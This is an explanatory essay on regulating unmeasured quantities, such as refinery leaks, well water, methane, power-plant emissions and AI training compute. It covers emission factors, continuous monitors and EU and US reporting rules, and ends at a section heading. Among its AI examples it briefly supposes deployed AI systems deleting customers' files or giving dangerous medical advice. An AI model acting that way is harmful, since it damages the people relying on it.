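# Regulating quantities that firms do not measure

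## Why a rule can target a number the firm does not have

Environmental, water and safety laws often impose duties that depend on a quantity. A firm that releases more than a set number of tonnes of a gas pays a tax or needs a permit, and a firm whose equipment injures people must report how often. Some laws on artificial intelligence now work the same way. All of these laws depend on somebody being able to supply the number, but in many industries nobody has recorded it. The regulator then receives an estimate calculated from other data and assumptions, although the rule appears to require a value recorded directly by an instrument or log.

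A refinery loses gas through thousands of valves, seals and tank roofs. Most of these have no instrument to measure the loss, yet a rule may limit or tax the total the refinery loses each year.

A pumping limit restricts the volume of groundwater a farm can pump from its own well. Without a meter on the pipe, the farmer knows which fields got water and what the electricity cost, but not how much water was pumped.

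An AI developer runs computers for months to build a new model. Some laws impose extra duties once the total computation passes a set amount, so the developer, the regulator and the public all have an interest in that total.

A law may require an AI developer to notify an authority of incidents involving a system already in use, such as deleting a customer's files or giving someone dangerous medical advice. But the developer learns of these incidents only if somebody notices them and passes the news on.

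An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During a training run, software adjusts those numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit the training data. The computing is done on AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model, and the relevant law defines what counts toward that total. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which different legal rules apply to the model or its developer.

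The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to reach it. Above the threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defends compute as the best available stand-in for a model's capabilities before release. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and it rises with spending, so the duties fall on the firms with the most money.

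### From a quantity to a finding of compliance

For a farm with a water meter, a rule can define the regulated quantity as the cubic metres drawn from a particular well between 1 January and 31 December. The meter records the water drawn, and the farmer calculates the year's total by subtracting the January reading from the December one. The farmer then sends the total to the water agency as a self-report, which is a number the regulated firm produces and submits about itself. An inspector can verify the total by reading the same meter or comparing the total with the electricity company's bills. Verification is a check by someone other than the firm, against evidence the firm does not wholly control. The agency applies the rule by comparing the total with the farm's allowance.

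Without a meter, a farmer can still report a figure for water use by multiplying the irrigated area by the amount of water the crop usually needs. An inspector can check the area and the multiplication, but not how much water the farmer actually pumped, and no one can measure last summer's pumping afterward. If the farmer mends a leaking pipe, the reported figure stays the same, so the rule gives the farmer no reason to make the repair.

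In the United States, large facilities must report each year how much of every listed toxic chemical they release, but the statute requires only "reasonable estimates" from available data and adds no monitoring requirement. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004), a law-review article on why environmental law produces so little information, cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of the 1996 reports. Manufacturers based fewer than 20 percent of their estimates on monitoring data and roughly 80 percent on purchase or inventory records.

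Infrequent records also leave gaps in what a firm knows. For some storage tanks, federal rules required a visual inspection only once a year and then allowed up to 45 days for a repair. Wagner estimates that a tank could leak toxic gas for over a year without the firm breaking the rules.

### Random error and bias

Regulators can tolerate random errors in an estimate far more easily than a consistent bias, because random errors mostly cancel when added together. Suppose a plant has 100 valves that each leak 10 kilograms of gas a month, for a true total of 1,000 kilograms against a limit of 900. An inspector with an imprecise but unbiased instrument misjudges each valve by about 3 kilograms, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the total is 3 × √100 = 30 kilograms, or 3 percent, and the inspector correctly finds the plant over the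 limit.

The plant's own engineer instead uses a table that assigns 7 kilograms to every valve. The total comes to 700 kilograms, which is 30 percent too low, so the plant appears to comply. Adding another thousand valves would leave the total 30 percent too low because the table is biased, meaning that its error is consistently in one direction. Engineers can detect this bias only by comparing the result with measured values, not by repeating the calculation.

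Random error can turn into bias when the firm chooses the calculation method. If three defensible calculations give 850, 1,000 and 1,150 kilograms, a firm can file the lowest and formally comply without falsifying anything. When a rule depends on one event, such as a single training run, there may be no other errors to offset a random one.

The EPA's study of the toxic-release reports found that facilities systematically under-reported releases to the air and transfers of waste off site, in some cases by as much as half the true amount. An agency that added up thousands of these reports, expecting the errors to cancel out, would have underestimated the national totals.

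### Unmeasured, undefined or withheld

A missing or doubtful number looks much the same to a regulator whatever the cause. The firm may have no instrument to measure it, the law may never have settled what the quantity includes, or the firm may know the number and withhold it. These causes need very different remedies. For example, ordering a firm to install meters does not make it disclose a figure it already has.

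Firms do not measure most leaks. The quantity can be clearly defined, as kilograms of a named gas escaping from a site in a year, but the firm does not have an instrument at each valve. Firms do sometimes withhold what they know, however. Wagner writes that Union Carbide had advance notice of its methyl isocyanate leak at Bhopal, India, and delayed warning the neighbourhood for more than an hour after the gas escaped.

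Farms also do not measure well water wherever their pumps lack meters. The quantity is somewhat hard to define, because part of the water a farm pumps may seep back into the ground, and a rule has to state whether that part counts. Once a meter is running, the remaining obstacle is that the farmer may not have to show anyone the reading.

Compute is different, because AI developers usually do keep records of how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, includes figures on how the company divides its computing among different purposes, which it could hardly produce without usage data. Developers can calculate FLOP from chip records, but there is often no agreement on which computation to include in the total. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, a term that Erben and colleagues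 think needs clarifying. A developer may use one model to write practice text for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the main run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the practice text took another 4 × 10²⁴. The model exceeds the European threshold only if the computation for the practice text counts, and even perfect logs would not show whether it does. Erben and colleagues propose counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to updating the released model's parameters, with listed exceptions.

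Proposals to restrict particular uses of compute face the same difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate computing that makes AI more capable from computing for other purposes, such as safety research. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and they want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work to escape it.

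The other obstacle for compute is secrecy. When Erben and colleagues wrote, several companies had recently released reasoning models, but only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and said outsiders had generally guessed too high. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post from the day after the disclosure, records that a separate clarification was needed to establish that the figure covered the later stages of training as well as the first.

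A count of incidents can fail in all three ways at once. People disagree about whether a harmful answer is an incident if nobody acted on it. Many failures go unnoticed, so the detection rate is unknown. A company that notices an incident may not disclose it. The quantities can also interact. For example, according to IT之家, McCandlish argued that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

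### Why firms do not measure

The obvious reason a firm lacks a number is the cost of measuring it, which is a real obstacle at a site with thousands of valves. Wagner, building on work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, makes this argument about research into whether products are toxic, which is expensive and often inconclusive. The argument applies only partly to measuring quantities, because a water meter gives a usable number on its first day, while a cancer study may run for years without producing one. Wagner also thinks modest spending could reveal a lot, for example about how much an oil refinery is polluting the air.

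A second reason is that the business may have no use for the number. Firms carefully track what they buy and sell, but a farmer with a private well typically pays for electricity and not for water, and a refinery has no customer for the gas that escapes. Wagner argues that firms also gain little from good news about safety, because buyers cannot check or compare such claims. AI chips are an exception because they are so expensive that a developer has its own reasons to know who is using them.

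Unless a specific rule requires a firm to find out, it is also safer not knowing, because knowledge can create liability. In American tort law an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, and a company's internal research can supply the proof. Regulation can also discourage firms from measuring. Firms must report a sudden release of a hazardous substance once it exceeds a set amount, between one pound and five thousand pounds a day depending on the substance, but they generally need not measure the release. The duty depends on knowledge, so a firm that never checks may never have to report. Wagner gives the example of Beatrice Foods, which could lawfully ignore its waste seeping into groundwater until somebody else discovered it. She also points out that a document already in a firm's files is open to discovery in a lawsuit, and that concealing it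 from an agency can be a crime.

Sometimes a firm's supplier or customer has the data instead. The electricity company knows how much power a pump drew. Some AI developers mainly rent their computing from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A business that builds a product on someone else's model may see failures that the model's developer never hears about. It is then harder for the firm to measure the quantity, but the regulator can verify it more easily because another company has the data. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers could confirm a developer's usage without seeing its proprietary information.

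Wagner's evidence for deliberate ignorance consists largely of case histories, including tobacco, breast implants and the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. These show that companies sometimes choose not to know, but not how often. She allows for exceptions, such as firms that study their own pollution to head off lawsuits and picketing, or managers who do not follow the financial logic. Richard Pierce, responding in 1998 to earlier proposals by Wagner and by Margaret Berger, agreed that tort law created a problem here but rejected their solutions. One of his worries about such reforms was that there is no natural limit to the testing that might add to knowledge of a risk. This objection seems weaker against a rule that specifies one quantity and one instrument, since the firm can tell when it has done enough.

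### Building the measurement into the rule

Cynthia Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from violations rather than ignorance. Giles (2022) writes in *Next Generation Compliance* that for most environmental rules at least a quarter of regulated facilities are in serious violation, and that for many rules the EPA has no idea what the rate is. She attributes the violations to the design of the rules. She has little patience for arguments about whether companies are good or bad, because violations often follow from a series of poor choices, or a failure to choose, without anyone deciding to break a rule. This is a milder view of motive than Wagner's, but the difference may not matter much for drafting rules. A firm that has never thought about its leaks and a firm that prefers not to know about them will both go on not measuring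 until a rule makes that more trouble than measuring.

In *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, an admiring review, Coglianese (2023) lists the tools Giles recommends for this purpose, including continuous monitoring, worst-case figures in place of missing data, and putting the burden of proof on the firm. He also shares her doubts about performance standards, which require a result but let the firm choose how to reach it. That freedom is a main attraction of such rules, but it makes compliance harder to establish without reliable metrics and monitoring.

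Other reviewers, especially economists, wanted firmer evidence about which devices work, including statistically valid sampling of regulated sites and studies of how past rules had performed. Giles replied in *The Real World is Messy* that governments have strong reasons to do neither. Inspecting a random sample means sending scarce inspectors to sites that nobody suspects, and an agency that evaluates its own programme may find that the programme failed. She prefers rules that require data from nearly every source in close to real time, which would make sampling unnecessary and let each facility see its own performance.

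Her answer is persuasive where an instrument is cheap enough to install at every source, as it may be for wells. It is less persuasive for a refinery's valves, or for AI incidents that no log records. In those cases, closely examining a modest random sample with good equipment may be the only affordable way to learn how biased everyone else's estimates are.

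## Calculating emissions from published averages

Most firms that report air pollution do not measure it directly. They multiply something they do measure, such as the fuel they burn, by an emission factor, which is a published average of the pollution released per unit of activity. The method is cheap and works well for some gases, but for leaks it has repeatedly given totals far below what outside scientists measured.

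### The calculation

The EPA publishes its emission factors in a collection known as AP-42. The EPA's *Introduction* (2024) to the collection gives the standard equation:

E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

E is emissions, A is the amount of activity, EF is the emission factor, and ER is the percentage by which control equipment reduces emissions.

Suppose a boiler burns 20,000 tonnes of coal a year and the published factor is 5 kilograms of dust per tonne. Without any controls, it would release 100,000 kilograms. If a filter stops 99 percent of the dust, the firm reports 20,000 × 5 × 0.01 = 1,000 kilograms.

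The firm knows it burns 20,000 tonnes of coal a year because it pays for the coal. The emission rate of 5 kilograms per tonne comes from tests at other plants, and the filter's 99 percent efficiency may come from its manufacturer. These figures give reported emissions of 1,000 kilograms, but a small error in the filter's efficiency can change the total substantially. If the filter stops only 98 percent, the boiler releases 2,000 kilograms. The total also nearly doubles if the filter stops 99 percent but is out of action while the plant burns 1 percent of its coal, which is less than four days' worth. That coal releases 1,000 kilograms, and the rest of the year adds another 990.

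The EPA tells users to allow for startups, shutdowns and malfunctions when they estimate a year's emissions. A plant that keeps no record of when its filter was off can only guess at the allowance. Users also have to count pollution that never reaches the control equipment. If a hood draws in 90 percent of the fumes from a process and a burner destroys 98 percent of those fumes, the overall reduction is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88 percent.

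### How the EPA derives and rates its factors

EPA's *AP-42, Compilation of Air Pollutant Emissions Factors from Stationary Sources* covers more than 200 categories of source, from boilers to acid plants. Engineers typically derive a factor by sampling the gas in the chimneys of several plants, dividing the pollution by the fuel burned or product made during the test, and averaging the results. Some factors come instead from engineering estimates or from a material balance, in which engineers measure how much of a substance enters a process, subtract the amount that leaves in products and waste, and assume the rest escaped.

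Between 1995 and 2018 the EPA graded each emission factor from A to E. A factor would probably get an A if it was based on ten or more tests at randomly chosen plants, all using one valid method. It would get an E if it was based on a single test by a questionable method, and a D or an E if it was borrowed from a similar process. The agency now scores the test reports against a fixed list of questions and labels each factor highly, moderately or minimally representative.

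Even a top grade means only that the factor represents the industry's average well. If four plants release 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilograms per tonne, the average is 3, which is wrong for all of them. The EPA acknowledges that some factors average test results that vary as widely as this, fivefold or more, even after its engineers have accounted for the main differences in process.

The tests can also be biased. Firms often test equipment when it is new and they believe it is working properly, and testers usually avoid the conditions that make emissions fluctuate. A factor built from such tests leaves out broken equipment and periods when emissions fluctuate.

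For these reasons the EPA recommends against using the factors to set a plant's permit limit or to decide whether it complies. It points out that a limit set at the average would put roughly half the plants in a category in violation, because they release more than the average. But regulators and firms have come to depend on the factors. The EPA's Inspector General reported in 2006 that the factors were used for about 80 percent of emissions determinations, and that by 2004 about 62 percent of the rated factors had one of the two lowest grades.

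### Reasonable estimates and reductions on paper

The toxic-release reports that Wagner criticised go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. They also cover recycling and pollution prevention, according to EPA's *EPCRA Section 313 Questions & Answers* (2024). EPCRA is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

Section 313(g)(2) of the Act requires no new monitoring. Firms may use monitoring data that other laws already make them collect, and may make "reasonable estimates" where such data are not readily available.

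The inventory showed large falls in toxic releases during the 1990s, and officials often cited it as proof that publicity alone could make firms clean up. Some of those falls were real, but reported releases can also drop because a firm has changed how it calculates them. If the boiler's owner switches to a newer factor of 4 kilograms per tonne, the boiler's reported dust emissions fall by 20 percent even if its actual emissions stay the same.

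Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, looked at facilities that had reported some of the largest changes in their waste. They traced much of the decrease to paperwork. In particular, firms had reclassified on-site recycling as part of production, which they did not have to report.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared trends in the air emissions that firms reported with concentrations measured by the EPA's own monitors. The measured drops were not always as large as the reported ones. The paper also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural data sets, about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit this pattern. Firms may have invented some numbers,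 but rounding and repeated use of the same factor might also disturb the digits, so the comparison with the monitors is the stronger evidence.

Reporting thresholds can also create reductions that exist only on paper. A facility reports a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. If its use falls just below that amount, its releases disappear from the database, even though they may be nearly as large as before. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

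### Measurements by outsiders

The inventories proved inaccurate in Houston, Texas, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of petrochemical plants and had some of the worst ozone pollution in the United States. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and certain carbon compounds. In August and September 2000, as part of the Texas Air Quality Study, scientists from government laboratories and universities flew aircraft carrying instruments through the plumes downwind of the plants.

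An aircraft records the concentration of a gas, which researchers must then convert to kilograms per hour. In a paper on ozone formation in Houston, Ryerson, Trainer and colleagues (2003) did this by comparing other gases with nitrogen oxides, whose emissions were already recorded by monitors in the larger chimneys. If a plume contained twice as much ethene as nitrogen oxide by weight, and the plant was releasing 100 kilograms of nitrogen oxide an hour, it had to be releasing about 200 kilograms of ethene an hour. By this method, emissions of ethene and propene, two highly reactive gases, were roughly ten to a hundred times higher than the inventories showed.

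Texas had planned to make industry cut its nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent, partly because the error in the inventory made the reactive gases look unimportant. After the study, the state lowered that requirement to 80 percent and added controls on the reactive gases, including those from flares and cooling towers.

A rule the EPA adopted in 2015 requires oil refineries to measure leaks in a way that doesn't need an instrument on every valve. Refineries hang small sampling tubes around their fence lines and send them to a laboratory every two weeks to find the concentration of benzene, which causes cancer. Each refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, which removes most of the benzene that has blown in from elsewhere. If the difference averages more than 9 micrograms per cubic metre over a year, the refinery must look for the cause and fix it.

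The EPA set the limit for benzene at refinery fences at 9 micrograms per cubic metre because its modelling put no refinery above that level. The modelling used refineries' own emission estimates and assumed that they complied with the new rule. The Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, later reviewed the results for the year to September 2019 and found ten refineries over the limit, the worst of which, in Philadelphia, was at about five times the limit. Most refineries were below it, so the data do not show that every estimate was too low. Calculating a refinery's yearly emissions from the concentration at its fence also requires information about the wind. But an operator can learn from a high concentration that there is a leak to look for, which is not possible with a calculation from emission factors.

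The largest body of evidence concerns methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined ground measurements at several hundred production sites with data from the rest of the supply chain, then checked the result against aircraft surveys of regions that produced about 30 percent of US gas. It estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3 percent of the gas it produced. This was about 60 percent more than the estimate in the EPA's national inventory, which relied heavily on emission factors.

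A much larger study, *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024), combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions, covering 52 percent of the country's onshore oil production and 29 percent of its gas. Losses ranged from 0.75 percent of gas production in one region to 9.63 percent in another. The weighted average was 2.95 percent, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. The two studies covered different places, and Sherwin's regions do not represent the whole country, so the results are not evidence that the gap has widened since 2015.

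Aircraft measurements also have weaknesses. The instruments cannot detect small leaks, so Sherwin and colleagues had to simulate them. The timing of flights can also skew the results. Vaughn, Bell and colleagues (2018) studied a gas field in Arkansas where workers cleared liquid from the wells during the day, releasing bursts of methane while the survey aircraft were flying. This timing explained most of the difference between the aircraft's figures and the calculated ones in that field, but it seems less likely to explain a threefold gap across 15 campaigns.

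### Why rare large leaks defeat averages

Alvarez and colleagues thought the inventory was probably too low because its methods missed emissions that occur when something goes wrong at a site, such as a tank hatch being left open. A calculation based on the number of tanks at a site gives the same result whether the hatch is open or shut.

Such faults are rare, but they account for most emissions. In 11 of the 15 campaigns that Sherwin and colleagues analysed, fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions.

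Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sites leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other 10 leak 200 kilograms an hour. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour, or about 3 kilograms per site. To set an emission factor, an agency picks 30 sites at random and measures them perfectly. The chance that it picks none of the ten large leakers is about 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. If it picks none, its factor is 1 kilogram, and it underestimates the total by two-thirds. If it picks one, the factor is (29 + 200)/30, or 7.6 kilograms, and its estimate is about two and a half times the true total. Over many repetitions the errors would cancel, but an agency usually does the study once and may use the factor for decades.

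A perfect factor of 3 kilograms would give the correct total but be useless for individual sites. It would charge 990 of them for three times what they leak, and the ten worst for about one-seventieth of what they leak. Only 1 percent of these sites exceed the average, so the EPA's remark that about half of all plants exceed it does not hold here either.

The control term in the equation can be wrong in the same way. Gas companies burn unwanted gas in flares, and the usual assumption is that a flare destroys 98 percent of the methane. Plant and colleagues (2022) flew through the plumes of more than 300 flares in three US oil regions. They found that some burned poorly and a few were unlit, so flaring as a whole destroyed only about 91 percent of the methane and about 9 percent escaped, rather than the assumed 2 percent.

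A bigger random sample would help, but it would be better to leave large leaks out of the average. An aircraft or satellite can screen every site for large leaks, and an emission factor can then be used to estimate the small ones, which vary much less.

### Where an average is good enough

Emission factors work best for carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, so emissions depend almost entirely on how much carbon the fuel contains, whatever the condition of the equipment. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a molecule of carbon dioxide 44, so each tonne of carbon yields 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide. The firm also has a reliable record of its fuel from its bills. The result is still an estimate, but its main input, the quantity of fuel, is measured.

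Suppose a plant burns a tonne of methane, which contains 750 kilograms of carbon. If 99 percent burns completely, the plant releases 2,723 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 10 kilograms of methane. If a fault reduces that share to 98 percent, the plant releases 2,695 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 20 kilograms of methane. The fault changes the carbon dioxide by only 1 percent but doubles the methane, so a regulator could safely accept an emission factor for carbon dioxide but would need an instrument for methane. The EPA makes a similar distinction for material balances. It considers them suitable when most of a material escapes, as with the sulphur in fuel, and unsuitable when only a small part of it does.

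Factors are also the only practical way to cover very small sources. A city planning its air policy needs a total for all household boilers, but nobody will put an instrument on each one. The planner can tolerate a large error at each house as long as the average is about right. Factors are also useful before a plant is built, when there is nothing to measure. The EPA advises that factors are adequate where a poor estimate would cause little harm, but that a firm may need a more expensive method where the environmental or legal risk is high. The risk is high when a rule charges by the tonne or sets a limit close to what plants actually release.

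### Reporting rules in late 2026

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires about 8,200 large emitters to file yearly figures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Many of them calculate carbon dioxide from fuel records, which is a sound method. The programme was weaker on oil and gas, which it covers under rules called Subpart W. The EPA strengthened and expanded those rules in May 2024 (EPA, *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*). Among other changes, firms must separately report unusually large releases, of 100 kilograms of methane an hour or more, which the older averages had tended to miss.

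Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, collected industry forecasts of the new rule's effects. One consultant expected some companies' reported methane to rise by four to ten times, and another expected an increase of about 16 percent. The gas producer EQT cited the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. These are paper increases, the reverse of the paper reductions in the toxics inventory, and a reader comparing 2025 with earlier years could easily mistake them for new leaks. Santarsiero writes that many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the reporting programme while privately pressing it to loosen the methane rules.

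In September 2025 the agency proposed to end reporting for most industries. Local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently, and the rest of the oil and gas industry would be excused until the 2034 reporting year (EPA, 2025). The agency cited that summer's budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. In May 2025 it had already removed its regulation for a charge on excess methane.

By early December 2026 the EPA had not finalized the proposal, but it had twice postponed the deadline for 2025 data. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and in October a further rule (EPA, 2026) moved it to 10 March 2027. Firms must therefore still report, but they have not yet had to file anything for 2025. Meanwhile, some states are expanding their own reporting, according to the law firm Beveridge &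 Diamond (*With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*). The EPA has also failed to publish its national greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and the University of Maryland has produced a substitute (Lyon, *The University of Maryland steps up*, 2026).

The European Union has gone further toward compulsory measurement. Its Methane Regulation (2024/1787), in force since August 2024, gradually moves oil and gas operators in the EU away from emission factors. Their first reports, due in August 2025, could rely on generic factors. Since February 2026 they have had to quantify emissions source by source at the sites they operate. From February 2027 they must also measure emissions from whole sites, for example from a drone or a vehicle, and compare the results with the sum of the individual sources. If the two differ significantly, the operator must find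 out why. The comparison would reveal emissions from an open tank hatch that the source-by-source figures had left out.

The regulation also covers imported fuel, but the EU has delayed this part. Importers were to show that their suppliers' monitoring, reporting and verification matched the EU's. Industry and producer countries strongly opposed this, as the Brussels think tank CEPS recounts in *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, and the European Commission proposed a one-year delay. On 19 November 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a two-year delay. According to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026), the importers' duties will now start on 1 January 2029 instead of 1 January 2027. EU producers and importers will also have to report methane intensity, the amount of methane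 released per unit of energy produced, from August 2030 instead of August 2028.

The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224. Only the Council's formal endorsement remained. The amendment postpones the import rules but does not change the timetable for EU operators to measure sources and sites. A gas company in the EU will have to check its calculations against measurements of whole sites from February 2027, about two years before its foreign competitors have to show anything equivalent.

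## Requiring a certified instrument: monitors on power-plant chimneys

Since the mid-1990s, power plants in the United States have had to measure their emissions far more thoroughly than European gas companies will have to in 2027. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to reduce sulphur dioxide, which comes from burning coal and oil and makes rain acidic. The programme's measurement rules, in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require coal-fired plants to install a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), a set of instruments that record the concentration and flow of gases in a chimney around the clock.

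The programme limits sulphur dioxide through cap and trade. The EPA issues a fixed number of allowances, each covering one short ton of the gas (about 907 kilograms). Companies can buy and sell allowances, but after each year ends a plant must hold at least one for every ton it released. A plant that under-reported by 100 tons would have 100 extra allowances to sell, and the buyer could release 100 more tons.

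### Installing the monitors

A coal-fired unit, meaning a boiler and its generator, needs one instrument to measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney and another to measure how fast the gas is flowing. A computer multiplies the two readings:

E = K × C × Q

E is the pounds of sulphur dioxide released per hour, C is the concentration in parts per million, and Q is the flow in cubic feet per hour. The constant K, 1.66 × 10⁻⁷, converts the result into pounds. At 400 parts per million and 50 million cubic feet an hour, the unit releases 3,320 pounds, or 1.66 tons, an hour. If either the concentration or the flow reading is 5 percent low, the calculated emissions are also 5 percent low.

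Coal units also have to monitor nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide. The gas monitors must take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and the computer averages each hour's readings, according to the EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009). Units that burn oil or gas may instead meter their fuel and test its sulphur content, and the smallest may use default emission rates that the EPA has deliberately set high.

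Part 75 also lets coal units calculate carbon dioxide from fuel records, but none of them did when the guide appeared. They already had a flow monitor for sulphur dioxide, so they needed little extra equipment to measure carbon dioxide. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, three EPA officials who worked on the programme, add in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006) that coal varies in composition and that many ways of recording how much a plant burns are inaccurate. Calculating carbon dioxide from fuel is therefore less reliable for coal than for natural gas, which a plant can meter precisely.

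The plants with the earliest emission limits had to have working monitors by 15 November 1993, according to *Subpart A—General* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Their limits took effect in 1995. Most other plants needed monitors by January 1995, five years before their limits began. This gave the EPA and the companies time to find faults in the instruments before compliance depended on the readings.

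### Certification and daily checks

A plant must have its monitors tested and certified. At least 21 days before testing, it sends the EPA and the state a plan that describes each instrument, its location and the formulas the computer will use. After the tests, the plant has 45 days to apply for certification, and the agency has 120 days from the application to object. If the monitor passed its tests and the agency does not respond in time, the monitor is certified by default.

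Most of the tests use cylinders of gas with a known concentration, traceable to standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For seven days, technicians feed the gas into the monitor and compare its reading with the label on the cylinder. For sulphur dioxide, the difference must generally stay within 2.5 percent of the span, which is roughly the highest concentration the plant could produce. Technicians also test the monitor at low, middle and high concentrations, because an instrument that is accurate at one level may be wrong at another. They also check the computer, including whether it fills gaps in the data correctly.

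A plant that misses the certification deadline generally has to report the highest emissions it could produce for each hour until its monitors pass. It therefore needs extra allowances from the first day of delay.

Once the monitor is certified, the plant checks it every day the unit runs, using one gas at or near zero concentration and another at a higher one. The daily check allows a larger error, up to 5 percent of the span. If the span is 1,000 parts per million and the cylinder contains 900, any reading from 850 to 950 passes. The plant repeats the three-level test every quarter.

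Plants can also detect a faulty flow monitor between major tests. A boiler sends roughly the same volume of gas up the chimney each time it produces a given amount of electricity, so the computer divides each hour's flow by output and compares this ratio with the one from the last major test. If the flow monitor starts to read low, the ratio drops.

### The accuracy test and the bias adjustment

Bottled gas shows whether the analyser works, but the sample that reaches the analyser may still be wrong, for example because air is leaking into the pipe that carries it from the chimney. Once or twice a year, a test team therefore measures the gas in the chimney with its own equipment while the plant's monitor is also measuring it. The team must use one of the EPA's published procedures, called reference methods. Comparing the two sets of measurements is called a relative accuracy test audit.

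The team makes at least nine paired measurements with the monitor and the reference method. To find the relative accuracy, it calculates the average difference between them, adds a margin for random scatter, and divides by the reference average. Suppose the reference method averages 500 parts per million and the monitor 485, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. The average difference is 15. For nine pairs, the margin is 2.306 × 12/√9, or about 9.2. The relative accuracy is (15 + 9.2)/500, or 4.8 percent.

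The limit is 10 percent, so this monitor passes. Because it also scores better than 7.5 percent, the plant has to repeat the test once a year instead of twice, which saves money. Schakenbach and colleagues reported that results averaged 2.5 percent or better.

A monitor can pass the test and still be biased. In this example, its readings are 15 parts per million too low on average, which is more than the 9.2 that random scatter could plausibly explain. The plant must then multiply every later reading by a bias adjustment factor, here 1 + 15/485, or 1.031, until a new test shows that the bias is gone. Without this correction, a plant that releases 10,000 tons a year would report about 300 tons too few.

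The adjustment can raise a plant's reported emissions but not lower them. A plant whose monitor reads 3 percent high therefore has to give up allowances for gas it never released, unless it repairs the monitor. This gives plants a reason to fix errors in both directions, though those that leave a high reading uncorrected slightly raise the reported national total.

The test is also only as accurate as the reference method. Gas often swirls as it rises through a chimney, and the EPA's standard flow method can count some of this sideways motion as upward flow. A monitor adjusted to match that method will then read too high. The EPA now accepts alternative methods that correct for swirling and for the slower gas near the chimney wall.

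The plant hires the testers or uses its own staff, which is a conflict of interest. It must announce the tests in advance so that regulators can send observers, and a company official must certify the data under penalty of fine or imprisonment.

### Hourly records that anyone can inspect

Part 75 requires a figure for every hour the unit burns fuel, including the startups, shutdowns and malfunctions that emission factors often miss. The plant sends the hourly figures to the EPA electronically within 30 days of the end of each quarter, in a format all plants use.

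Software checks each report before and after the plant submits it. The EPA also runs checks that it does not share with the plants. For example, it looks for units where the fuel energy going in does not match the electricity coming out, and it uses the results to choose which plants inspectors should visit. The EPA's older reports were on paper and had no common format, so staff would have had to do this by hand.

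The EPA publishes each plant's hourly data, so allowance brokers, academics and competitors can examine it. Schakenbach and colleagues write that quarterly reporting helped mainly by catching honest mistakes early. They counted nine enforcement cases related to monitoring in about ten years.

### The missing-data rule

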